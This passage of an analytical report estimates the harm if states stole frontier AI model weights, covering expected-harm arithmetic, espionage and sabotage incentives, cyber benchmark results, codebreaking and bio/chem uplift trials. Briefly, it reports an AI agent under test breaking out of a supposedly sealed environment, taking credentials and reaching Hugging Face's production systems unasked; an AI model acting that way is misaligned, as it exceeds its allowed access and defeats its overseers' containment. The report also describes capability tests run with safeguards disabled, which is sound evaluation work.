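| Added harm if the theft succeeds | 9 | 36 | 20 |
| Added harm, allowing for the chance of theft | 2.7 | 3.6 | 0.4 |

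State A is the most dangerous attacker in the table and the most likely to steal the model, but a successful theft would add the least to the harm it does. It already does 100 points of harm a year, and its own developers will match the stolen model in six months. A successful theft by State B would add four times as much harm, because the model doubles what State B's hackers can do and State B would otherwise wait a year for an equally good open-weight model. State B is only a third as likely to succeed, but its expected added harm is still higher.

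How thefts rank by added harm depends on the defender's goal. For the non-state misuse goal, suppose a state that steals the model has a 5 per cent chance of soon losing it or selling it to a criminal group. For lead denial, the harm is the number of months of lead the developer loses. Suppose State A is six months behind and has enough hardware to make full use of the model, while State B is 24 months behind but has hardware for only a tenth of what it would like to do.

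| Goal | State A | State B | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization goal (points of harm) | 2.7 | 3.6 | Not counted |
| Non-state misuse goal (points of harm) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Lead-denial goal (months of lead lost) | 1.8 | 0.24 | 0 |

State B is the main worry for weaponization, the criminal group for non-state misuse, and State A for lead denial. In the second row, the two states together contribute as much as the criminals' own attempts, so a developer that cares only about criminals still has some reason to keep foreign agencies out.

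The ranking for weaponization could easily change. State A would overtake State B if its chance of theft were above 40 per cent. If State A secretly had an equally good model already, its theft would add no harm. If Anthropic is right about the skill gap, the criminals' figure of 30 points a year should be closer to State B's 80.

A small chance of catastrophe could change the estimate even more. Suppose State B could carry out an attack causing 50,000 points of harm, but only with the stolen model. A one in 1,000 chance that it would do so adds 0.1 × 0.001 × 50,000 = 5 points, more than all its hacking adds. A one in 10,000 chance adds half a point. Nobody knows enough about any real government to say which of those probabilities is closer to the truth.

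### Restraint with weapons and with spying

States usually have much to lose from being caught. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) notes that a state that might secretly tamper with American models risks diplomatic damage and retaliation if the victim identifies it. Such a state also may not want to use up its limited supply of secret software flaws on a minor target. The same considerations apply to a state deciding how to use a stolen model.

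States have the strongest reasons for restraint with weapons that could kill very large numbers of people. A government that used one could expect the victim and its allies, some of which have nuclear weapons, to do everything they could to find the culprit. A contagious disease could also spread back to the attacker's own population. These risks are less likely to deter a small terrorist group that expects to die or has no territory to lose. This is a good reason to estimate that a state is much less likely than a terrorist group to use the same weapon.

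A state can build a weapon without using it. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them. An estimate for a weapons programme therefore needs both the chance that scientists use the stolen model to develop the weapon and the much smaller chance that the government uses the weapon. Developing it does some harm even if the government never uses it, since a weapon in reserve can intimidate other countries, and someone may steal it or use it in a later crisis.

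Defenders can rely on little restraint in espionage. Lee reports that Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted 2.4 million attempted intrusions a day against government networks in 2024 and 2.63 million in 2025. Most were probably automated probes that did no damage. When Lee visited Taiwan in July 2026, officials and business people mentioned the number without much alarm, as a normal part of life, which is more telling than the number itself.

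In August 2026 the American authorities seized internet domains used by a Chinese contractor group the FBI calls QTFY. By Lee's account, the group had been operating since May 2018, and the company it worked for had China's Ministry of State Security and military among its clients. The group's targets included NASA and the Senate. Its eight years of operating against a country with nuclear weapons suggest that the hackers' employers did not expect severe punishment. Herpig thinks Beijing accepts loose behaviour by its hackers as a consequence of operating at scale, and is likely to stop tolerating it only when it does Beijing more harm than good.

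Governments also carry out sabotage short of war, though less often. Axelrod and Iliev discuss Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. It went undetected for 17 months and probably set Iran back by about six months. Shortly after it became public, Iran attacked 30,000 workstations at the Saudi oil company Aramco. In both cases, governments were willing to damage another country's property when they thought enough was at stake.

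The chance that a capable intelligence service would use a stolen model for espionage is close to 100 per cent. The chance that it would use one for sabotage depends heavily on the political situation. Past behaviour is a decent guide to both. Mass-casualty attacks are hard to estimate this way because they have been too rare to show whether their probability is small or tiny.

### Attribution when no company is watching

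Deterrence works better when the victim can find out who attacked. A provider can share what it knows with the authorities, as Anthropic did in some of the cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), but a stolen copy has no provider to do this.

Investigators would still have the traces the attack left behind, but these may not reveal which model the attackers used. In July 2026 a group of up to eight AI agents mapped 21 Taiwanese government systems over four days, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Lee writes that the Israeli firm Dream, which described the attack, could not determine which model the agents used. The attackers had built their tool from open-source software, and nothing suggests that they used a stolen model, though the victims might never have known if they had.

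A private copy of a model mainly removes the quickest way to discover a campaign, and hides less about who is behind it. Investigators identified QTFY through its servers and business ties, and they could do the same with a group that used a stolen model, even without knowing which model it was. The computers that relay an attack, the choice of targets or an informer inside the agency could also help identify the group.

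If a stolen model makes attacks harder to attribute, that may only slightly change the chance that a state uses it for ordinary espionage, because states that are caught often continue anyway. *The Cyber Gap*, by Ferren, Segal and Doshi, argues that the United States lacks a credible deterrent against Chinese hacking even with the attribution it has now. The effect is probably larger for sabotage, where a government might hold back only because it expects the victim to identify it and retaliate.

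A stolen model could also point investigators towards the wrong country. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to China's critical infrastructure. He did not say that either had been used in an attack. If a third country stole one of these models and used it to attack a Chinese power company, and investigators recognised the model, Beijing might well suspect Washington first.

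### Keeping the theft secret

A thief has good reasons to hide the theft as well as the attacks. A developer that learned of the theft could tighten its security, warn software makers about the flaws its model can find, and ask its government to respond. These steps would shorten the thief's advantage or make it harder to exploit. Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that a state can reveal a secret military capability to gain political advantage, or hide it so that it still works in a war. They find that states are more likely to reveal a capability when the adversary may be unable to counter it. A victim can do a lot to counter a stolen model, so secrecy is the better choice for the thief.

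Some developers seem to have expected a thief to show off a stolen model. The Washington Times (2024) reported a second-hand account of a security official at an American AI lab who was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembling the lab's work had appeared. Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, which had heard the account from an insider, was puzzled that the labs expected this.

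The need to keep the theft secret limits some uses of the model. A state could not openly threaten another country with it, and might avoid operations so advanced that only one known model could have carried them out. It would probably also keep the copy within a small group, so fewer of its hacking operations would benefit. But most intrusions use ordinary methods and would not reveal the theft. Secrecy therefore does little to reduce routine espionage, and it may prolong the state's advantage because the developer does not know about the theft.

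### How a crisis or war changes the estimate

Axelrod and Iliev built a mathematical model of when to use a secret means of breaking into a target. It depends on three things: how much is at stake now compared with other years, the chance that the secret survives being used (which they call Stealth), and the chance that it survives another year unused (Persistence). The owner sets a threshold and acts only when the stakes reach it. The value of the secret is then

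> V = cG ÷ [(1 − wP) + cw(P − S)]

where c is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, G is the average gain when they do, P is Persistence, S is Stealth, and w is how much a gain next year is worth compared with one today.

Suppose the stakes each year are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, with Persistence P = 0.8, Stealth S = 0.4 and w = 0.9. Using the secret every year gives V = 3.5 ÷ 0.64 = 5.47. Waiting for stakes of 3 or higher raises V to (4/6 × 4.5) ÷ 0.52 = 5.77. If Persistence is only 0.1 and Stealth is 0.05, the best policy is to act at once, however low the stakes. Axelrod and Iliev treat the stakes for criminals and terrorists as roughly constant from year to year, so these groups should also act as soon as possible. States face rare events that matter far more than ordinary ones, which gives them more reason to wait.

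A stolen model loses value quickly even if nobody uses it, so under the formula, it is best to use it immediately. But the flaws it finds and the hidden access it helps to plant may last for years, and these are worth saving for a crisis. A sensible thief would hack heavily while the model is ahead, then save most of what it gained. Stealth is also higher because no provider is watching how the model is used, and this lowers the threshold. With Persistence at 0.8, raising Stealth from 0.4 to 0.7 makes it best to act every year.

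These results show the direction of an effect more reliably than its size. In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin object that several of the quantities are hard to measure, and they offer a model with fewer of them.

Some evidence suggests that states do prepare in this way. Statecraft & Strategy's *A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace* (2026) recounts that in May 2023 the American government formally warned about Volt Typhoon, a large Chinese state-sponsored penetration of American systems. Ferren and colleagues conclude that China built its hacking apparatus to gain leverage in peacetime and to cause havoc in a conflict. If so, the harm from a theft could stay almost invisible until a war began.

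War also weakens the reasons for restraint. A government already under attack has less to fear from exposure, and it may prefer disabling a power grid to bombing it. But cyberattacks in war have often achieved less than the attackers hoped. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reviews past cases and finds that cyberattacks helped mainly when one side was much stronger, as in Russia's war with Georgia in 2008. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its cyberattacks on communications and energy did limited damage, and Ukraine recovered quickly. The paper attributes this to the limits of human teams, which can prepare only so many targets and need time to replace a method once they have used it. It argues that AI is removing those limits, so attackers could do damage faster than the victim can repair it.

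If they are right, a stolen model would matter more in wartime than the past record suggests. But the state would also use its best alternative model much harder in a war, so the harm added by the theft would grow less than the total damage. The estimate also depends on the chance of war during the short time the advantage lasts. If State B in the example had a 2 per cent chance of going to war that year, the stolen model would have to add about 1,800 points of harm in the war, 45 times what it would add in an ordinary year, to matter as much as its expected peacetime hacking. Long blackouts in several large cities might reach that level, but attacks like those on Ukraine in 2022 probably would not.

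## Offensive cyber operations and codebreaking

Of the ways a state could weaponize a stolen model, hacking has the most test results. Government institutes have tested the best closed and open-weight models on the same hacking tasks, and the difference in their results gives a rough measure of what a state would gain by stealing a model instead of downloading one. How much that gain would help depends on which parts of an operation the state finds hard.

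### Where even a state runs short of people

An operation against another country's network has four broad stages. The hackers find a flaw in software that the target uses, break in, move from the first computer to the ones that hold what they want, and sort through what they copy. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American defence contractor Booz Allen, divides the middle stages more finely, but four are enough to show where skill is scarce.

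The most valuable software flaws are those the maker doesn't know about, because no fix exists for them. Well-made programs such as web browsers have several layers of protection, so turning a flaw into a reliable attack can be as hard as finding it. Few people in any country can do this work, and they take years to train. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, rates its hardest test tasks as suited to people with at least ten years' experience in cybersecurity.

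Breaking in often takes much less skill. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the AI-run campaigns seen so far exploited old software, default passwords and services that victims had left exposed to the internet. A large intelligence service has plenty of people who can do that, so AI mainly lets it attack more targets at once.

Moving through a network takes judgement, because a careless step can set off an alarm and waste months of work. States have good operators, but each can handle only so many networks. Current models are uneven at this work. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in tests by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best one 18 months earlier. But the models did much worse when they had to manage several processes at once or work out, without the source code, how a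 program functions.

Sorting stolen documents mostly takes staff time. An agency that copies a million documents never has enough people who can read the language and recognise what is important. A model doesn't have to be the best in the world to help. The rented model in the GTG-1002 campaign already did this job, and an open-weight model on the agency's own network could probably do it nearly as well.

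A better model helps a state with a good hacking service most against well-defended targets, both in finding and exploiting unknown flaws and in staying hidden afterwards. The best closed models are quickly getting better at finding and exploiting such flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which models looked for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 per cent for the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite", so a state's very best people still seem to have an edge.

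In July 2026, an AI agent running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the models with reduced safeguards in what it thought was a sealed environment. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's production systems. Nobody had told them to attack that company, but a state that stole such a model could direct it at targets it chose.

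### The Kimi K3 assessment

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* is the most detailed public comparison of how well closed and open models hack. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the American counterpart of AISI. The two institutes published the assessment on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and a few days before its weights were due.

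They used two tests. ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University developed, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model has to exploit these flaws, and it earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. That last stage, full code execution, can give the attacker control of the target.

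The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 computers in four sections. An attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to carry out the rest of the attack by itself. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

| Test | GLM-5.2 (open, June 2026) | Kimi K3 (open, July 2026) | Best American closed models |
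|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% |
| Full code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the closed models' ExploitBench average, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the zero for GLM-5.2.

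The second row matters most to an intelligence service, because an attack that can crash a browser but not take it over is of little use to a spy. Kimi K3's 32 per cent came entirely from the lower levels. Its score of zero out of 41 on full code execution is fairly robust. A model with a true success rate of 7 per cent would get that score about one time in twenty, but a true rate anywhere near the closed models' 49 per cent is out of the question.

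The network test is weaker evidence. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, whereas the two strongest closed models had finished it six and seven times. A model with a true success rate of 30 per cent would succeed at most once in about 15 per cent of such tests, so the real gap could be much smaller than it looks. A state also has professional operators who can take over when a model gets stuck partway through, get past the obstacle and hand the work back, whereas a criminal with no training may have to give up.

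UK AISI and CAISI caution that their results are preliminary and that Kimi K3's overall hacking score has a wider margin of error than other models' scores because it rests on ExploitBench alone. They also note that the simulated network has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberately built route to the goal. They conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it access. An intelligence service would need far more capability than that against a foreign defence ministry.

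The institutes also switched off the closed models' safeguards to see what the models could do at their best. This is the right comparison for estimating the harm of a theft, since a thief could also run the model without its safeguards. It would be unfair for deciding whether to let customers rent a model, because they would get a version that refuses some requests. Kimi K3 attempted every attack despite its own safeguards.

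Kimi K3 was far behind at hacking, even though Moonshot's models are close to the frontier at ordinary programming. The Decoder suggests that distillation may be part of the reason. A developer that trains its model on a rival's answers can't easily collect the ones that the rival's safeguards block, including those that demonstrate the most dangerous hacking skills. Moonshot denies that it built Kimi K3 this way, and a lack of training data or interest could explain the gap just as well. But if The Decoder is right, a state would gain much more hacking ability by stealing a model's weights than by distilling the model.

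### How many months open models lag

AISI measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model that scored about the same as a new open one, then counting the months between their releases. In July 2026, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or taking apart a program, with five attempts at each. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. The higher figure comes from simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it had fewer networks than short tasks. It also couldn't tell whether a model had stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next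 step or because it had lost track of a long plan.

The lag can vary a lot with the task. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking even when it was released. V4-Pro was far cheaper, though, at about $1.19 for a full attempt at the network, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for Opus 4.5. A state that only wants to attack a very large number of weak targets might prefer it to a stolen model.

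Timing mostly explains why these numbers seem to conflict with the Kimi K3 assessment, in which the open models achieved no full code execution and the closed ones achieved it on half the tasks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. By July, the open models had caught up with the closed models of the previous winter, but not with Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. AISI said at the time that its estimate did not predict whether open models would make the same jump.

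AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that by December Moonshot's newest model had matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security than AISI's earlier test network. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, four and five months after Mythos 5. AISI concludes that the gap between open-weight and closed models "has broadly held" since July, although the models anyone can download have become much more capable.

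Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one score, finds a similar lag. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give October's best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, a hacking score of 160. GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April, which puts the open-weight model six to seven months behind. Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some scores are based on only a few tests.

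Closed models have since improved again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers the hardest network the institute has built, which has better defences and no planted route for the attacker. Both Astra models, again with their safeguards off, got through it in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 all failed. A state that stole GPT-6 Astra in December could therefore have attacked better-defended networks than a state that downloaded the best free model. If the pattern holds, the second state would catch up by the middle of 2027.

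The worked example assumed that a stolen model would keep State B ahead of open-weight models for a year, so it counted a successful theft as 36 points of harm. With AISI's lag of four to seven months and everything else unchanged, the theft would count as 12 to 21 points (36 × 4/12 and 36 × 7/12). If State B stole the model a few months before its release, those months would add to its lead.

The lag could also grow, because developers of open models may withhold some skills. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot told the press it had removed hacking material from the model's training data before publishing the weights. AISI's result suggests that the removal was not very thorough, or that general programming ability makes up for much of the missing material. Still, outsiders can't treat a published model as a sure guide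 to what its developer could give its own government. If Moonshot still has the material, it could train a model that is better at hacking than the one it published.

### How a risk model treats the strongest attackers

Few people have tried to estimate harm from test scores, and a higher score does not necessarily mean more harm. Murray and colleagues have made the most thorough attempt so far that covers attackers up to the state level. They use RAND's scale of attackers, which goes up to OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

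The estimated risk from each kind of attack depends on four quantities: how many groups attempt it, how often each group tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. An attack has to get through many steps, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of getting through each one. Experts estimate how each quantity would change if the attackers had a model with a given score on two public hacking tests. Language models stood in for most of the experts, and they usually predicted less help from AI than the human experts did.

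AI affects the same four quantities differently for a top state unit than for criminals. It can create many new criminal groups by making the work easier, but it can't create many new OC5 units, since only a few countries can afford one. An OC5 unit's gains have to come from more attempts, a higher chance of success or more damage each time. Murray and colleagues also distinguish target uplift, the ability to go after bigger and better-defended victims. A ransomware gang may gain a lot from this, but an OC5 unit probably gains less because it can already reach most targets if it tries hard enough.

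Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern of AI helping weak attackers most. A simple calculation with invented figures shows why AI could help either weak or strong attackers more. Suppose an attack has five steps and the attacker must succeed at each one.

| | Top state unit | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success at each step, without the model | 90% | 40% |
| Chance of success at each step, with the model | 95% | 60% |
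| Chance that the whole attack succeeds, without the model | 59% | 1% |
| Chance that the whole attack succeeds, with the model | 77% | 8% |

The model makes the criminals almost eight times as likely to succeed, and the state unit only 1.3 times as likely. But over a hundred attempts, the state unit gains 18 extra successes and the criminals only seven, even though the model raises the state unit's chance of success at each step by just five percentage points. Which attacker seems more worrying depends on whether an analyst compares relative improvement or counts extra break-ins. The state unit's targets are also likely to be more important.

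The research does not establish how much an OC5 unit would gain from stealing a model. It compares attackers who have AI with attackers who have almost none, but every serious state now has at least an open-weight model, so a stolen model would give it only part of the estimated gain. The research also measures harm in money, which is a poor guide to what states do.

The models helped attackers most with breaking in, running code on the victim's machines and doing damage. This overlaps only partly with what states lack. Help with doing damage is very useful to a state that wants to sabotage many targets in a war, but almost useless to one that wants to read a minister's mail secretly.

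Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* mentions sceptics who point out that GPT-5.5, which did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, launched without causing a catastrophe. This is decent evidence against the most alarming forecasts. It is weaker evidence about theft, because OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 with safeguards and could watch its customers, and because successful state espionage would not look like a catastrophe from outside.

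An attacker also needs more than the model. Booz Allen argues that testers should judge the whole system, including the tools around the model and how much freedom it has to act. The company sells cyber services and calls for more American spending on AI for attack and defence, so it benefits if the threat is seen as large, but its argument is sound. GTG-1002's operators had to build their own framework before a rented model could run their campaign. An intelligence service could also build one for a stolen model, and would probably already have one for its open-weight models.

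### Codebreaking and stored messages

Some uses of a stolen model are worth far more to a state than to a criminal, and codebreaking is the clearest example. Intelligence services can record encrypted messages they cannot yet read and store them in the hope of decrypting them later. This takes access to cables or satellite links, a lot of storage and the patience to wait years. Criminals rarely have any of these, and most of what they would record, such as card numbers, would be worthless by the time they could read it. Diplomatic messages and the names of informers, by contrast, can stay valuable for decades.

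The victim also can't repair the damage. A company can patch a flaw in its software, but a government that learns its encryption is weak can protect only its future messages, not those another state has already recorded. Suppose an agency began recording a ministry's traffic in 2020, the ministry changed its encryption in 2028, and the agency found a way to break the old system in 2030. The agency could then read eight years of messages. If each message stays sensitive for 15 years, the oldest would still do harm until 2035 and the newest until 2043.

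The length of a thief's lead matters less for codebreaking than for hacking. A stolen model that is five months ahead gives a state roughly five months of better hacking. But if the state uses the model to find a mathematical weakness in an encryption scheme during that time, it can exploit the weakness across its whole archive of intercepted messages, even after everyone else has an equally good model.

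The usefulness of such a weakness depends on how much it reduces the work. Trying every possibility for a problem of size 256 takes 2²⁵⁶ steps, which is beyond any conceivable computing effort. If the stolen model found a method that runs in quasi-polynomial time, the work would grow faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than with exhaustive search. One typical formula of this kind gives about 2⁶⁴ steps, which a state with enough computers could manage. If the method needed a powerful quantum computer, though, the state would have to wait until it had one.

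The consequences also depend on which encryption has the weakness. Governments are replacing the systems in common use with new ones meant to resist quantum computers. If the weakness is in the new systems, governments would have reason to re-examine them before relying on them. A weakness in the old systems would be a reason to switch faster. It would also expose far more stored messages, because most of what intelligence services have recorded uses the old systems.

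It is much harder to estimate how much a stolen model would help a state with codebreaking than with hacking, because there is no equivalent of ExploitBench for discovering new attacks on encryption. General ability gives some idea. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier on general tests. But a thief might take a model that the developer uses only internally, and outsiders can't measure how far such a model is ahead of anything on sale. The thief could then look for weaknesses in encryption before anyone else had a comparable model, and keep them secret.

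The states best able to exploit mathematical weaknesses in encryption also need the least help finding them, because a large signals intelligence agency already has an archive of recorded messages and a staff of mathematicians. A small country might gain much more skill from the stolen model but have few recorded messages to use it on, unless it had access to a major communications cable or an ally that shared its recordings. Most encryption fails for reasons unrelated to its mathematics, such as a software mistake or a stolen key, and a state can exploit those by ordinary hacking. Any given theft is unlikely to lead to a new mathematical attack on a widely used system, but the harm from one could be so great, and so hard to undo, that it deserves a separate line in the estimate.

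### Would defenders adapt in time?

A common counterargument is that a stolen model loses its value quickly because defenders have the same model. The developer can run its own copy over the world's important software to find the flaws a thief would find and have them fixed, even if nobody knows about the theft. This protects users only if defenders find the same flaws, someone writes a fix for each, and users install the fixes.

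AI has sped up the first step, finding vulnerabilities. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes an exponential rise in vulnerabilities. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that the immediate problem may be that frontier models are finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

The other two steps depend on who maintains the software. A company like Microsoft has a big security staff and can send fixes to users automatically. Small companies or volunteers maintain much of the world's other software.

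The developer's own search for flaws does much to shorten a thief's advantage only if repairs keep pace with it. In the earlier example, a state knows of 40 secret flaws. If the developer's copy of the model found half of them and maintainers fixed every flaw reported to them, the thief would lose 20. If maintainers fixed only one in ten of the reported flaws while the thief was still ahead, the thief would lose two.

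Fixing a flaw can also help attackers for a while. With open-source software, anyone can read a fix as soon as the maintainers publish it, which may be days or weeks before users receive the update. Jaeho Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each.

That experiment used a free model, which matters for judging how much harm a theft would do. Slow patching makes every attacker more dangerous, including those who have stolen nothing. If thousands of known flaws are open at any time, a state can get into most ordinary organisations with GLM-5.3 and has little need of a better model. A stolen model helps mainly against targets that install every update promptly, because attackers need an unknown flaw to get into them. Slow patching therefore makes the stolen model's advantage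 last longer, but leaves fewer targets against which that advantage matters.

After a wave of critical flaws in widely used software in the autumn, people in the industry began to talk of "Black October". Lambert cites a report that specialists who respond to break-ins were under strain, but he takes this as a sign that the system is working, because people and money are pouring in to repair the internet. He expects the number of new flaws to level off, but only after a long time. Each program has a limited number of flaws, so AI should in the end favour those who can fix them. A thief who steals a model today would benefit from the years before that happens.

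None of the evidence suggests that defenders would adapt within the four to seven months that a stolen model stays ahead. In most cases, the thief will lose its advantage before defenders adapt, because its rivals will have published or built a model that is just as good.

### The view from Beijing

Chinese officials have the same fear about American models. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber in an article for the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Martin reports that Chen called the models signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities because they speed up the discovery of flaws and the writing of malicious software. Chen described a new phase of "vulnerability industrialization, fully automated attack and defense, and AI versus AI".

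Chen listed hacking among six AI risks, after the threat to China's political and ideological security. He also wanted China to set up a comprehensive system for controlling AI risks soon, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Such a system would give a security minister more influence, so his warning is not neutral evidence of danger. But his concern seems to be part of a wider change. Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, describes how the hacking ability of the top models is leading Beijing to rethink AI's dangers.

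China's position differs from America's because the attacker Chen has in mind, the United States, would not need to steal a model. American agencies can ask American companies for theirs. Better security at Anthropic or OpenAI would not protect a Chinese power company from the United States, but it would help protect that company from any third country that might steal a model. This gives Beijing a small interest in the security of its rival's AI companies.

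AISI describes the months before an open model catches up as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws in their systems first. Chinese defenders lack that access because Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models in China. A Chinese power company, for example, spends those months exposed to attackers who may have a better model, and can begin the same kind of search only when a Chinese developer catches up.

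## Weapons programmes and military use

An AI agent can do most of a hacking operation alone, because nearly all the work happens on computers. But to develop a weapon, someone has to obtain materials, build the weapon, test it and find out why it failed, and a government with a weapons programme already employs people to do this. A stolen model helps them only with reading, calculating, planning and writing software.

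### Novices, expert teams and whole programmes

Suppose three groups get hold of Model X. Two science graduates want to make a known poison or pathogen. A team of experienced scientists wants to design an agent nobody has made before. The managers of a national weapons programme want to speed up all its research.

Model X can explain to the graduates what an expert would consider obvious, such as what a failed result means. That could give people with no chance of success a small one, which is alarming if there are many such people. The same explanations are of little use to a state laboratory whose staff have made the agent before. The laboratory would instead use Model X for specialist knowledge that it would otherwise have to recruit someone to provide. Its managers would also get extra labour in every department that does desk work.

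Novices were the main worry at first. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Academic trials have also focused on beginners. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) was a small pilot with people who had never worked in a biology laboratory, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, notes that earlier hands-on studies were rare, and either very small or short. These trials are a poor guide to what a state would gain, because no state would give weapons work to beginners.

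The same caution applies to reassuring statements from developers. Anthropic's description of the uplift from its Claude Sonnet 5 model as limited referred to "threat actors who otherwise lack the ability to develop such weapons", a group that does not include established state programmes.

### Trials with scientists

Anthropic has published most of the available evidence on how much models help trained scientists. It ran two trials of Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, in which scientists with PhDs planned catastrophic attacks, generally using a version of the model without refusal training.

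In the biological trial, five teams each had a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the least in acquiring and producing the agent. Reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. In the chemical trial, seven chemists used the model while three had only the internet. The chemists with the model did significantly better, and their plans looked plausible on paper, but the model could not solve the problems of large-scale production. With only three people in the comparison group, one unusually weak chemist could have made the model look much more helpful than it was.

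The strongest sign that language models can give expert-level help came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists, each teamed with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, including two world leaders, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Independent graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

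Six teams are too few to show that generalists with a model do better than specialists with one. If expertise made no difference, generalists would still take the top two places one time in five. But that result would be surprising if specialists still had a large advantage. The time saving is less certain, because no team did the task without AI, so the graders had to guess at it.

Anthropic repeated the exercise later in 2026 for Claude Mythos 5.1, with two specialist teams and three generalist ones. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, though the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs. The specialists did better because they noticed small technical problems, such as a tradeoff between resistance genes that the model had not mentioned. Seven of the nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model.

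Anthropic also had defence experts rate how much help Mythos 5.1 gave in developing an attack, on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could provide). The biologists' median score was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists gave it a 3, which means it is about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and another gave it a 0. No expert has yet given any of the company's models a 4.

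Newer models are not always better at helping people write virology protocols. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, describes a trial in which people wrote these protocols with help from AI models, and nobody produced a complete one. Participants made an average of 5.6 critical errors with Opus 4.5, 6.6 with the newer Opus 4.6, and 4.3 with Mythos Preview.

The models also make mistakes that an expert can correct more easily than a novice. Mythos 5.1 presented guesses as real figures, and some of its estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more. Users who knew how to challenge it tended to catch such errors, while others carried them into their plans. Anthropic found that chemists with more expertise got more from Mythos 5, which weakens the common assumption that AI mainly helps amateurs. A state laboratory may benefit less from basic explanations, but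 its experts can get the most out of the model's other help.

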